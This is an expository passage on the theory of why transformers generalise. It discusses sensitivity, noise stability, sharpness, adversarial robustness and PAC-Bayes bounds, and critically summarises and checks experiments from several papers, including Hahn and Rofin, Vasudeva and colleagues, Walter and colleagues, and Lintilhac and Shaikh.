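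One experiment suggests that volume in parameter space does not fully explain which functions transformers learn. In *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a GPT-style transformer had 10,000 training steps to learn the parity of a group of bits. It reliably learned parities of 16 bits from a fixed set of 8,000 examples, but failed on parities of more than 10 bits when given fresh examples throughout. Fresh examples rule out more wrong functions, so they should have helped a learner that randomly sampled parameter settings that fit the examples. The difference must therefore come from the path that training takes.

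Gradient descent can find a sharp minimum when fitting the data requires a sensitive function, at least on 25-bit inputs. In 39 successful training runs on 25-bit PARITY, Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness rose dramatically just as the loss fell to zero. It later declined but stayed well above the level for less sensitive functions.

### Filling in random functions of ten bits

A preference for low sensitivity should show most clearly when the training data omit many of the possible inputs. To test this, Hahn and Rofin generated ten random functions of 10 bits, each assigning an independent random label to each of the 1,024 possible strings. They trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the strings, with ten training sets of each size per function. Each trained transformer then labelled all 1,024 strings, which gave the complete function it had learned.

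The learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the true ones, and the gap was larger when the training set was smaller. A random function of 10 bits has an average sensitivity of about 5, because flipping any one bit changes the answer half the time.

To compare the sharpness of the solutions, Hahn and Rofin then trained new transformers on all 1,024 strings, labelled either by the true function or by a learned one. They trained five networks for each learned function. The networks fitted to the learned functions were less sharp. The amount of training data cannot explain this difference, because every new network had to fit all 1,024 strings. Measuring sharpness only on the original training strings gave almost the same values.

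The result agrees with the volume argument but does not show that flatness guided the original training. A method that copied the answers of similar training strings would also tend to produce a less sensitive function, and under the theory, such functions should have flatter solutions anyway. A stronger test would vary how strongly training favours flat solutions and check whether the sensitivity of the learned functions changes.

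The preference did not improve generalisation here either, because the true answers on unseen strings are independent coin tosses, so any method gets about half of them right.

### Noise stability

In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) argue that average sensitivity is too crude a measure of simplicity, because it considers changes to only one input at a time and does not extend naturally from bits to real numbers. Noise stability instead measures how little the output changes when all inputs change at once.

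For bits, let X be a random string and Y a copy of X in which each bit stays the same with probability (1+ρ)/2 and flips otherwise. The noise stability of f is the average of f(X)f(Y). For real-valued inputs, Haris and colleagues use Gaussian X and set Y = ρX + √(1−ρ²)Z, where Z is independent Gaussian noise.

The two measures are related because any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, each over some subset P of the bits. Writing λ_P for the weight and |P| for the number of bits in the subset,

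average sensitivity = Σ λ_P² |P|, and noise stability = Σ λ_P² ρ^|P|.

Average sensitivity can be the same for a function that depends slightly on every bit and one that depends entirely on a single bit. For example, a function with a squared weight of 0.99 on a constant and 0.01 on the parity of 100 bits has an average sensitivity of 0.01 × 100 = 1, the same as FIRST. But at ρ = 0.9, its noise stability is 0.99, compared with 0.9 for FIRST.

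Noise stability can also give a tighter limit than average sensitivity on how much a function relies on large parities. In this example, average sensitivity implies that at most 6.7% of the squared weight is on parities of 15 or more bits. Noise stability lowers the limit to 1.3%, close to the true 1%. But for FIRST, where the true share is zero, noise stability gives a looser limit than average sensitivity, 12.6% rather than 6.7%.

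Haris and colleagues calculated such limits for four language models, and noise stability gave the lower limit each time. For RoBERTa, the limit fell from 0.19 to 0.02.

Another of their arguments is weaker. In the models they examined, only 5 to 10 of 256 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence on the output, whereas a general theorem allows up to 1,024. But at most ten tokens can each have a tenth or more of the total, so the low count provides little information about transformers.

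Haris and colleagues also added a reward for noise stability to the training loss. For each input, the model made a second prediction from a copy with some tokens replaced at random, and the reward grew with the overlap between the two predictions. With this reward, the model needed about 3,300 steps to generalise on addition modulo 113, instead of 4,500. They report a similar speed-up on parities of two or three bits hidden in longer strings. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, the model reached high validation accuracy in about 75% fewer steps.

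It is unclear why the reward helps. Modular addition is very unstable, since replacing either number almost always changes the answer. On the hidden parities, noise stability naturally fell during training until it matched that of the true function. The reward also grows when the model becomes more confident in the same prediction, which may explain part of the speed-up. The experiments did not measure how well the models tolerated changes to their weights, so they do not show that stable functions have flatter solutions.

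### Why PARITY fails on longer inputs

Training on short strings corrects only errors that show up on short strings. Suppose training leaves the counting weight of Chiang and Cholak's hand-built PARITY network at 1.005 instead of 1. For a string with 50 ones, the count is 50.25, which is still closest to 50, so the network answers correctly. For a string with 200 ones, the count is 201, and the network gets the parity wrong. Training on strings with at most 50 ones would do little to correct the weight.

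Hahn and Rofin conclude from Theorem 6 that the problem is general, and that training would have to reach a solution exactly for a transformer to compute PARITY at all lengths.

MAJORITY is less sensitive than PARITY to parameter errors at practical input lengths. A network with its threshold at 0.502 instead of 0.5 misclassifies only about 5% of random 1,000-bit strings, all with nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s. The same error in the PARITY network's counting weight is enough to produce the wrong answer on a typical string of that length.

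Trained transformers show the same contrast. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) tested them on counting, majority and parity tasks, using longer strings than in training. The training strings had up to 50 symbols for most tasks and up to 256 for the hardest. On one test set, accuracy on the majority tasks stayed above 96%. The transformers also generalised robustly on the counting tasks, but not on the parity tasks.

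The paper presents this as support for a different hypothesis, that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short program can compute the function in C-RASP, a simple language based on counting. Both explanations predict that MAJORITY will generalise better than PARITY, so comparing these tasks cannot show which is correct.

### When a preference for low sensitivity helps

Hahn and Rofin stress that a preference for low sensitivity does not guarantee good generalisation on real data. This preference helps if the true rule has low sensitivity and the data contain errors. Suppose the rule is FIRST on 10 bits, but 10% of the labels are randomly wrong. A network that reproduced every label would have an average sensitivity of about 2.4 instead of 1. A preference for less sensitive functions would move the network towards the true rule.

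The same preference hurts generalisation if the true rule is PARITY. Suppose a transformer trains on half of the 1,024 ten-bit strings and fits them perfectly, but its average sensitivity over all the strings is 5 instead of PARITY's 10. Each wrong answer can lower the sensitivity by at most 10 at its own string and by at most 1 at each of that string's ten neighbours, so at least a quarter of all 1,024 answers must be wrong. Since the training answers are all right, at least half of the answers on unseen strings are wrong, which is no better than guessing.

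## Does tolerance of changed parameters go with tolerance of changed inputs?

Hahn and Rofin proved that, for long inputs, a transformer that is highly sensitive to its input must also be fragile in its parameters. The link is weaker in ordinary trained networks. Those that tolerate parameter changes often tolerate random input noise too, but this tolerance of parameter changes does not protect them from input changes that an attacker chooses. A network can also tolerate small input changes and still be fragile in its parameters.

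### Noise, attacks and shifts

A network that tolerates random noise may still be easy to fool with an adversarial change, which is a small alteration that an attacker chooses to cause an error. Random noise is chosen without regard to the network, so it is less likely to alter the inputs that matter most. Flipping a random bit of a 100-bit string changes the output of FIRST 1% of the time, while an attacker can change it every time by flipping the first bit. For a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, the worst small change typically has about 55 times the effect of a random change of the same length, because the ratio is roughly the square root of the number of values.

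A shift in the data means that the network receives a different kind of input, such as longer strings or text on a new subject. These inputs need not be close to any training input, so the network's response to small input changes is a poor guide to how it will handle them.

### One linear layer

Suppose a layer multiplies a single input vector x by a weight matrix W to give z = Wx, and the rest of the network turns z into a loss L. Write g for ∂L/∂z, the slope of the loss in each entry of z. By the chain rule,

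∂L/∂W = g xᵀ and ∂L/∂x = Wᵀg.

The factor g appears in both. The parameter gradient has length ‖g‖‖x‖. The input gradient has length at most ‖W‖‖g‖, where ‖W‖ here means the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Combining the two gives

‖∂L/∂x‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∂L/∂W‖.

If ‖W‖ is 2, ‖x‖ is 10 and the parameter gradient has length 0.5, the input gradient has length at most 0.1.

*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) connects input gradients with sharpness by applying the same inequality to the network's output instead of the loss. If a network fits its training data exactly and the loss is half the squared error, the trace of the Hessian equals the squared length of the output's parameter gradient, averaged over the training examples. The average squared input gradient is therefore at most the trace times ‖W₁‖² / min‖x‖², where W₁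 is the first weight matrix and min‖x‖ is the length of the shortest training input.

This limits the input gradient only at the training examples. Extending this limit to nearby inputs also requires assuming that the parameter gradient does not grow too much when the weights move slightly.

Ma and Ying also measured both gradients in a fully connected network trained on pictures of clothing and in a convolutional network (VGG-11) trained on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). The two gradients were strongly correlated across solutions found with different learning rates and batch sizes.

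The trace in this bound depends on how the weights are scaled. In *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, Miyagawa (2026) proves a similar bound for a version of the trace that stays the same under any rescaling that leaves the function unchanged. The proof also assumes that the corrected parameter gradient is at least a fixed fraction of the first layer's gradient. The paper's experiment, on a network with ten hidden units, tests a different theorem about learning rates and sharpness.

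### When a weight change acts like an input change

A weight change ΔW has the same effect on z as an input change Δx if ΔW x = WΔx. For any Δx, one suitable choice is

ΔW = (WΔx) xᵀ / ‖x‖².

Changing a linear layer's input x by Δx has the same effect on its output as changing its weights W by at most ‖W‖‖Δx‖/‖x‖, so a 1% change in the input corresponds to a weight change of at most 1% of ‖W‖. If no weight change up to that size raises the loss much, no 1% change in the input does either.

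ΔW and Δx have the same effect on z for only one input at a time. Adding Δx to any input shifts z by WΔx, but the same ΔW has no effect on z when the input is perpendicular to x.

Many weight changes also have no matching input change. In the one-layer transformer that Turner, Wu and Batson built, the first MLP matrix turns 256 numbers into 1,024. Changing its input can move z in at most 256 independent directions, while random noise in the matrix moves z equally in all 1,024. So on average, at least three quarters of the squared length of the movement caused by noise lies in directions that no input change can produce.

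### Why the link weakens in a transformer

In a deep network, the inequality applies to each layer separately. Low sensitivity to a layer's weights limits sensitivity to that layer's input, but only the first layer takes the network's input. Noise in the weights of later layers can produce activations that no change to the network's input would produce.

A transformer also applies the same matrix to every token, so its parameter gradient is a sum over positions, and the terms can cancel. Suppose a network with one weight w takes two tokens with values x₁ and x₂ and outputs w(x₁ − x₂). When the tokens are equal, changing w has no effect, but changing either token still changes the output. The parameter gradient is zero while the input gradient is not, so the inequality fails.

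If the token vectors are perpendicular, cancellation is impossible and the inequality still holds with ‖x‖ replaced by the length of the shortest token vector. Ma and Ying list transformers among the networks their analysis applies to, but their inequality requires the first matrix to multiply a single vector. VGG-11 also reuses its weights, at different places in the image, and its two gradients were still strongly correlated, so the link can hold in practice where the proof does not apply.

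*Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) runs into the same complication when it relates flatness to the number of active units in MLP blocks. It derives the relationship for a single token and treats several tokens separately.

### How sensitive transformers are to noise in one token

*Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured sensitivity by adding Gaussian noise to one token at a time and recording how often the prediction changed, averaged over tokens and training examples. In images, a token is a square patch. In text, the noise was added to the token's normalised embedding, because swapping one word for another is not a small change.

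The table gives the sensitivity at the end of training. Values in different rows are not comparable, because the noise strength varied between datasets.

| Data | Transformers | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.001 and 0.005 | 0.083 (ResNet-18), 0.083 (ConvMixer), 0.367 (DenseNet-121) |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.010 | 0.045 (convolutional), 0.051 and 0.056 (fully connected) |
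| ImageNet photographs | 0.019 | 0.034 (ConvNext) |
| MRPC sentence pairs | 0.002 | 0.15 (LSTM) |
| QQP question pairs | 0.03 | 0.09 (LSTM) |

The transformers had the lowest sensitivity in every row. On CIFAR-10, all the networks had similar training accuracy, so a poorer fit does not explain the difference. Cutting the image into patches does not explain it either, since ConvMixer also works on patches but has no attention.

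The transformer's advantage was much smaller when the noise covered the whole image. With noise in one patch, ResNet-18 was about 17 times as sensitive as the vision transformer ViT-small. With weaker noise across the whole image, it was only about twice as sensitive (0.017 against 0.008). Vasudeva and colleagues prefer the one-patch measure because it separates the architectures more clearly, but that does not make it a better guide to robustness. This suggests that much of the transformer's advantage is specific to noise confined to one area, which fits the way attention dilutes a change at one position.

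### Training for lower sensitivity

Vasudeva and colleagues tested robustness on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 14 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise, weather effects and digital distortion. The vision transformers were more accurate than the convolutional networks on almost every kind. But the architectures differ in many ways, so this does not show that low sensitivity caused the higher accuracy.

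They therefore trained ViT-small to be less sensitive, using two methods. One added noisy copies of the training images, keeping the same labels. The other penalised the squared difference between the outputs for an image and for a copy with noise in one random patch. Both methods lowered sensitivity and improved accuracy on corrupted images, especially noisy and blurred ones.

This is better evidence because the architecture stayed the same. The gain on noisy images is expected after training with noise, so gains on other corruptions are more informative. Corrupting photographs shifts the data only mildly, since the objects and classes stay the same. The test did not include adversarial changes or text.

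Vasudeva and colleagues then measured flatness by adding Gaussian noise to the weights of ViT-small. With the sensitivity penalty, the average change in output fell from 39.2 to 9.0, and the share of predictions that changed fell from 53% to 40%.

The drop in output change may overstate the gain in robustness. A network can reduce the penalty by producing smaller outputs, which also change less when the weights change. Shrinking all outputs equally does not affect which predictions change, so the fall in the share of changed predictions, from 53% to 40%, is better evidence. But noise that changes 40% of predictions is not small, and the comparison covers only one architecture on one dataset. If the penalty also made the weights larger, noise of the same absolute size would be smaller relative to them.

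The linear-layer inequality implies that a small parameter gradient limits the input gradient. It does not predict the result of this experiment, in which reducing sensitivity to the input came with lower sensitivity to the weights.

### Flatness and adversarial attacks

*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound for adversarial changes. It splits an image classifier into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a vector φ of m numbers, and a last weight matrix w, which turns φ into scores for k classes. Relative sharpness, κ, is the squared norm of w times the trace of the Hessian with respect to w alone. With cross-entropy loss (the negative log probability of the correct class) and predicted probabilities pⱼ, it is

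κ = ‖w‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ).

If an attacker moves the input by a distance of at most δ, the loss rises by at most

L²κδ² / (2r²) + kmL⁶δ³ / (24r³).

L limits how fast the features change with the input, and r is the smallest length of φ. Lower sharpness shrinks only the first term. Suppose κ is zero, r is 1, and there are ten classes and 512 features. If L is 1, the bound guarantees that input changes up to 0.078 raise the loss by no more than 0.1. If L is 10, the same guarantee covers only changes up to 0.00078. A flat last layer therefore helps little if the features change quickly.

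The bound also assumes that the gradient with respect to w is zero for the example. With cross-entropy loss and finite weights, the gradient is never exactly zero, and for very small changes to w it can affect the loss more than the curvature does.

Walter and colleagues tested the role of flatness by multiplying w by a number s after training. A larger s makes the network more confident but leaves the ranking of the classes essentially unchanged. For example, if the scores of two classes differ by 2, the preferred class has a probability of 88%. Setting s = 5 raises the difference to 10 and the probability to 99.995%. Although ‖w‖² grows 25-fold, p(1 − p) shrinks so much that κ falls by a factor of about 90.

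They attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a standard method. It takes ten small steps up the gradient of the loss and changes each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The original network's accuracy fell to 0%. With s = 100, accuracy under attack was 93%, the same as on unaltered images.

But the scaled networks only seemed robust, because the altered images that fooled the original network also fooled them every time. Scaling had made the loss so flat around the original images that the attack could no longer find a direction to follow, but it had left the network just as vulnerable.

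Flatness did predict how the loss behaved very close to an image. Under a much weaker attack, the loss stayed nearly constant for some distance from the image and then rose abruptly. This distance was usually longer for images with lower relative sharpness, though the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. The distance was still too short to prevent wrong answers.

### Flat regions around wrong answers

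Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, tracked relative sharpness during attacks on four convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, it rose for about three steps, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept increasing. This happens because the formula for κ makes sharpness high near the boundary between two classes, where the network gives both similar probabilities, and low where it gives one class a high probability, even if that class is wrong. Low sharpness around an input is therefore not evidence that the network's answer is correct.

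The pattern was less clear in three language models with about 7 billion parameters. The attack added text to 100 harmful requests to make the models comply. In Vicuna, average sharpness rose and then slowly fell. The fall was weaker in Guanaco, and Llama 2 stayed in comparatively sharp regions. Some individual attacks on each model still showed the rise and fall.

These measurements cover only the models' last layer. In networks made of ReLU layers, the curvature of every earlier layer derives from that of the last one, but Walter and colleagues note that this does not hold for transformers because attention can add curvature. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how flatness and adversarial robustness are related in small transformers, although they do refute the general claim that flatness guarantees adversarial robustness.

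### Tolerant of inputs, fragile in parameters

The linear-layer inequality gives no upper limit on the parameter gradient. Suppose a network outputs w·x and every entry of w is zero. Changing the input then has no effect, but if x has length 100, moving w by 0.01 in the direction of x changes the output by 1.

The super weight in Llama-7B is a similar weakness. It produces a huge activation that stays the same when the prompt changes, but not when the weight is set to zero.

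Training on adversarial examples can also increase tolerance of input changes without making the loss flatter around the trained parameters. In experiments by Walter and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept its loss nearly constant under input changes about 20 times as large as those an ordinary one tolerated. Its Hessian trace was 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network. They attribute this to the adversarially trained network's lower confidence.

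Earlier studies disagree about whether the two kinds of tolerance generally go together. Walter and colleagues cite work that found flatter loss surfaces after adversarial training, including *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021). They also cite Kanai and colleagues (2023), who concluded that making the loss smoother in the inputs makes it less flat in the parameters.

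The disagreement may come partly from how sensitivity is measured. If training against input changes makes a network less confident, its outputs shrink and change less when the weights change, so the network looks flatter by the output measure that Vasudeva and colleagues used. But lower confidence raises p(1 − p), so the same network can look sharper by the Hessian trace. A fairer comparison would scale the noise to the size of each weight matrix and count how many predictions change.

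## Can tolerance of parameter noise guarantee good generalisation?

If a network still fits its training data after random noise is added to its weights, we can prove an upper limit on the average test loss of its noisy copies. The limit is tighter if the network tolerates more noise or if training has moved the weights less. For transformers, such limits are often too loose to be useful, and the tighter ones rest on strong assumptions.

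### Coarse weights and lucky fits

Suppose a researcher lists M networks before seeing any data, then picks the one that does best on m training examples. The longer the list, the more likely it is that some network on it fits by luck. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives a bound on this effect. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network on the list has an error rate on new data of at most its training error rate plus √(ln(M/δ)/(2m)).

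Storing each weight with fewer digits reduces the number of possible settings. A network with 1,000 weights of three decimal digits each has 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. With 100,000 training examples, there is at least a 95% probability (δ = 0.05) that its error rate on new data exceeds its training error rate by at most 0.19. With six digits per weight, this limit rises to 0.26.

A network that tolerates noise of size σ needs weights that are accurate only to within about σ, so its good fit is less likely to be luck. PAC-Bayes bounds turn this idea into a guarantee for weights that can take any value. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

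### A bound for noisy networks

The bound compares two clouds of random weight settings. The centre of one cloud, the prior, is a point θ₀ that the researcher chooses without using the training data, such as the random weights at the start of training. The centre of the other, the posterior, is the trained weights θ. In both clouds, every weight has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The KL divergence, which earlier sections used to compare predictions, here measures how far the posterior is from the prior:

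KL = ‖θ − θ₀‖² / (2σ²).

For a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m independent training examples:

average test loss ≤ average training loss + √((KL + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)).

Both averages are over noisy copies of the trained network. The bound follows from a sharper inequality in Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*.

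Suppose the squared distance ‖θ − θ₀‖² is 100, m is 100,000 and δ is 0.05. With σ = 0.1, the KL divergence is 5,000 and the penalty (the square root) is about 0.158. With σ = 0.2, the KL divergence falls to 1,250 and the penalty to about 0.079. With σ = 0.01, the penalty is about 1.58, which makes the bound vacuous, or uninformative, because the loss cannot exceed 1.

If the noisy copies make no errors on the training data, Maurer's inequality gives much lower limits. The average error rate on new data is then at most 4.9% for σ = 0.1 and 1.3% for σ = 0.2.

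The same inequality limits how robust a memorising network can be. If the labels are coin tosses, every network has an error rate of 50% on new data. For noisy copies to reproduce 100,000 such labels perfectly, the KL divergence must almost certainly be at least about 69,300 nats, or one bit per label. If the squared distance from the starting point is 100, σ must be below about 0.027. A memorising network must therefore either tolerate little parameter noise or have moved far from its starting point.

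More noise lowers the penalty, but it also raises the training loss of the noisy copies. For a smooth loss and a network that fits perfectly, the rise is about ½σ² tr H, where H is the Hessian of the training loss. In the example above, if the trace is 4, the best σ is about 0.16 and the limit on the test loss is about 0.15, while if the trace is 400, they are about 0.034 and 0.70. With the best σ, the limit grows as the cube root of the trace and shrinks as the cube root of the number of examples. Because the prior must not depend on the data, trying several values of σ adds a small extra penalty.

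The formula does not include the number of weights, but the total length of the noise grows with that number. With 2.9 million weights, noise of 0.1 per weight has a total length of about 170. If training moved the weights a distance of 10, as in the example, the network would have to keep its low training loss after a random move 17 times as long.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound limits the average loss of the noisy copies, not the loss of the trained network. In principle, the trained network could have a higher test loss than its noisy copies have on average. Noise usually raises the test loss, but the theorem does not prove that it must. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) derives bounds for a single randomly drawn copy instead of the average, but these do not cover the noise-free network either.

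The guarantee also assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not apply to a network trained on short strings and tested on longer ones.

### Bounds for trained networks

David McAllester published the first PAC-Bayes bounds in the late 1990s, and Langford and Caruana applied them to shallow neural networks in 2002. Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first useful bounds for deep networks in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017). They adjusted the weights and the amount of noise to make the bound as small as possible. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their upper bounds on the error rate were between 16% and 22%, while the actual rate was about 3%.

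Alquier reports that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later lowered the bound on the error rate to 2.79%, close to the actual rate of 2%. They used part of the training data to choose the prior and calculated the bound on the rest. If θ₀ is already a good solution, the remaining training has to move the weights much less.

Generalisation guarantees are harder to obtain for large language models. According to *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), standard PAC-Bayes bounds on their weights are often vacuous, largely because they have so many parameters. That paper bounds the error of a chosen prompt instead. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) seeks tighter guarantees by changing the form of the bound.

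Even a vacuous bound could be useful if it correctly ranked networks by generalisation gap. In a study of more than 10,000 networks, Jiang and colleagues tested two measures that combine sharpness with the size of the weights, as PAC-Bayes theory suggests. The measures' rankings scored only 0.360 and 0.398 for agreement with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suspected that the fixed formulas were partly to blame. They compared only pairs of networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and checked whether that network also had the smaller generalisation gap. With suitable measures, it did in most of the settings they studied. Sharpness under sizeable perturbations often worked much better than curvature at the trained weights, which supports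 measuring the effect of noise directly, as PAC-Bayes bounds do. The size of the network's outputs was a more reliable measure of complexity than the size of its weights, because rescaling can change the weights without changing the function.

Zhang and Louis (2025) are more sceptical. They argue in *Position* that small changes to training, such as a different learning rate, can greatly alter many such measures while barely affecting performance. A PAC-Bayes measure with its prior centred at zero was less sensitive to such changes than many others, but it completely failed to reflect differences in data complexity, which a good explanation of generalisation must capture.

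### A transformer built for sparse functions

Most PAC-Bayes bounds start from the weights of a particular trained network. Lintilhac and Shaikh instead designed a transformer by hand for a class of functions and bounded its norm and curvature. They then assumed that training finds a solution whose norm and curvature are no larger. The resulting guarantee depends on the function to be learned and can be calculated without knowing the learned weights.

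The functions are weighted sums of parities over groups of bits. Each parity is 1 if its group contains an even number of ones and 0 otherwise. The degree D is the number of bits in each group, and the sparsity ω is the number of groups. All coefficients in the sum are positive, and ω is at most the string length n. The main example has n = 20, D = 2 and ω = 10, so ten pairs of bits cover the whole string. PARITY has ω = 1 and D = n.

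The transformer has an attention layer, an MLP and a second attention layer, with one head per attention layer and no layer normalisation. In the first attention layer, each of the first ω positions attends to the bits of one group. Those bits have an attention score of 2 ln n and all others score zero, so a bit in the group gets n² times the weight of one outside it. In the example, the two bits of a pair share about 98% of the attention. If k of the D bits in the group are ones, the result is close to k/D.

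The MLP, which has 4(D + 1) hidden units, then converts this fraction to 1 if k is even and 0 if k is odd. Its output is flat around each possible value of k/D, so small errors in the first attention layer have no effect. The second attention layer adds up the parities with the right coefficients.

Since this network fits the function exactly, the trace of the Hessian of its squared error is twice the squared length of the output's gradient. Most of that gradient comes from the MLP, whose output must switch between 0 and 1 each time k/D changes by 1/D. This takes about 4D hidden units with output weights of about 4D, so a small change to a hidden unit's bias can change the parity output about 4D times as much. Squaring this and adding over 4D units gives 64D³. The coefficients contribute a factor of at most ω, so the trace is at most of order ωD³. In the example, the exact formula gives an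 upper bound of about 31,000. With groups of four bits instead of two, the bound would be about 205,000.

The main theorem applies to any trained network that fits its training data perfectly, provided that its norm and its average Hessian trace under noise are no larger than those of the hand-built network. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared error of its noisy copies on new inputs is then at most

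σ²(G + P/2) + 2v √((L/(2σ²) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

G is half the upper bound on the hand-built network's trace, and L is the upper bound on its squared norm. P allows for extra curvature that the loss may have where noise moves the weights. The prior is centred at zero, so the norm replaces the distance from θ₀. The number v measures how much the loss varies from one input to another. The theorem needs v because squared error, unlike an error rate, can exceed 1.

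### Testing the central assumption

Lintilhac and Shaikh trained small two-layer transformers on 8,192 random 20-bit strings to test whether trained networks have less curvature and smaller norms than the hand-built ones. They used 11 random functions for each combination of degree (1 to 5) and sparsity (1, 7, 14 or 20). The trained networks had a Hessian trace and a norm that were both roughly two orders of magnitude lower than those of the hand-built networks.

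Rescaling the MLP's two matrices can also improve the hand-built network without changing its function. In the example, multiplying the first matrix and the biases by about 1.7, and dividing the second matrix by the same number, makes the MLP's weights smaller overall and cuts the limit on the trace by more than half.

The experiment supports the assumption but does not fully test it. The theorem concerns the average trace under noise, while the comparison used the trace at the unperturbed weights. The theorem also requires a training loss of exactly zero, but training stopped once the loss was below 0.02. Lintilhac and Shaikh replaced some functions of degree 5 that were too hard for the transformer to learn, so the results describe only functions that training could fit.

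Lintilhac and Shaikh describe trained networks that closely matched the hand-built one as rare. They found one such match in a simplified transformer with about 1,000 parameters, where attention picked out groups of bits and the MLP output went up and down with the count. The theorem does not require a match, but if training finds a different kind of solution, the bound may be far from the true error.

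### How many examples does the guarantee need?

Lintilhac and Shaikh obtain P in two ways, which give two versions of the bound. In the first, they derive P mathematically, using worst-case estimates for every weight. In the second, they measure P by adding noise to the hand-built network and taking the largest result over ten random functions in each class. The measured values are far smaller, but the maximum over ten functions is not a proven limit for the whole class.

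For the example with ten pairs of bits, the purely mathematical version becomes informative only at about two billion training examples. There are 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, strings of 20 bits, so that many examples would include each string about 1,900 times on average, and a lookup table would do just as well.

Lintilhac and Shaikh describe the version with the measured term as already non-vacuous at 8,192 examples, but this is true only in a weak sense. Even without P, their formula gives a limit of about 1.19 on the squared error. Suppose the ten coefficients are equal and their squares add up to 1, the most that the theory allows. The guarantee then rules out a network that always outputs zero, which has a squared error of 2.75, but not one that always outputs the function's average, which has an error of only 0.25.

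With a million examples, nearly as many as there are possible inputs, the bound is 0.327 including the measured term, still above the 0.25 of a constant guess. Lintilhac and Shaikh calculate a higher value, 1.01, from an earlier bound by Edelman and colleagues that uses only the size of the weights. The comparison is rough because the formula for the earlier bound leaves out constant factors. The earlier bound also shrinks faster as examples are added, with the square root of their number rather than the cube root, so it eventually becomes tighter.

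The experiments match the bound's dependence on D and ω better than its absolute size. With 8,192 examples, the measured generalisation gap grew faster than linearly with the degree, and more quickly for functions with more groups. This agrees with the theory, but a similar trend would follow from any explanation in which transformers prefer low-degree functions.

### An assumption that does much of the work

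The value of v is a more serious problem. Lintilhac and Shaikh estimated it from the losses of trained networks on held-out data, found values between 0.01 and 0.1, and used 0.01. But a network that fits its training data perfectly and whose loss varies so little between inputs must already generalise well.

The training set of 8,192 examples contains about 0.8% of all 20-bit strings, and the theorem assumes that the loss on these is zero. If the average loss over all strings is μ, the condition on v implies that at most a fraction exp(−μ²/(2v²)) of strings can have zero loss. For this fraction to be at least 0.8%, μ can be at most about 3.1v, or 0.031. The assumption about v alone therefore gives a much lower limit on the trained network's average loss than the PAC-Bayes bound gives for its noisy copies.

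The standard proof of such bounds also needs the condition on v to hold for networks drawn from the prior. These networks have weights near zero and outputs near zero, so their squared error is close to the square of the correct answer. In the example with equal coefficients, that square ranges from 0 to 10, which is far too wide a range for v = 0.01. For these networks, v would have to be at least 1.6, which would make the second term of the bound at least 160 times as large for the same σ.

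The theorem also does not explain how training reaches a suitable solution. Lintilhac and Shaikh's idealised learner minimises a weighted sum of the training loss, the norm and the Hessian trace. As they acknowledge, this could favour a solution with a larger trace if its norm is small enough. For example, a solution with norm 1 and trace 15 has a lower total than one with norm 10 and trace 10, if both count equally. Ordinary training does not explicitly minimise the trace. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025), for example, analyses training itself, covering both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning.

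### PARITY in one pass and step by step

Lintilhac and Shaikh also use their bound to explain why writing out intermediate results helps with PARITY. In a single pass, D equals n, so the limits on the curvature and the squared norm both grow as n³. When the model writes out intermediate results, each step combines only two bits, so D is 2. The table compares the limits for a string of 20 bits.

| Method | Limit on Hessian trace | Limit on squared norm |
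|---|---|---|
| One pass (D = 20) | about 2,150,000 | about 135,000 |
| Step by step (D = 2) | about 3,100 | about 330 |

To get from squared error to wrong answers, they round the output to 0 or 1. The rounded answer can be wrong only if the output is off by at least ½, which means a squared error of at least ¼. If the average squared error is e, at most a share 4e of the answers can therefore be wrong. The chance of at least one error in n steps is at most n times the limit for a single step. For step-by-step computation, this leads to a limit of

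4n · exp(−m/(8v²) + (mσ²/(4v²))(2G + P) + L/(2σ²)),

where G, P and L have their values for ω = 1 and D = 2. The limit for a single pass has no factor n, but it uses the values for D = n, so the positive terms in the exponent grow at least in proportion to n. Lintilhac and Shaikh conclude that their limit on the error grows linearly with length when the transformer works step by step, and exponentially when it works in one pass.

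With a fixed amount of noise and a fixed number of training examples, the step-by-step limit grows faster than n, because L appears in the exponent and still depends on the length of the string. For D = 2 and ω = 1, L is 218 + 12(ln n)². The step-by-step method also needs a training set that contains the correct intermediate results, which the one-pass method does not need.

The exponential growth means only that the guarantee for the one-pass method soon becomes vacuous. The actual error may still be small, and a better proof might give a tighter upper limit. The evidence that one-pass solutions are fragile comes instead from Hahn and Rofin's theorem, which gives a lower limit on sharpness for long strings.

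## Do flatter solutions generalise better in small transformers?

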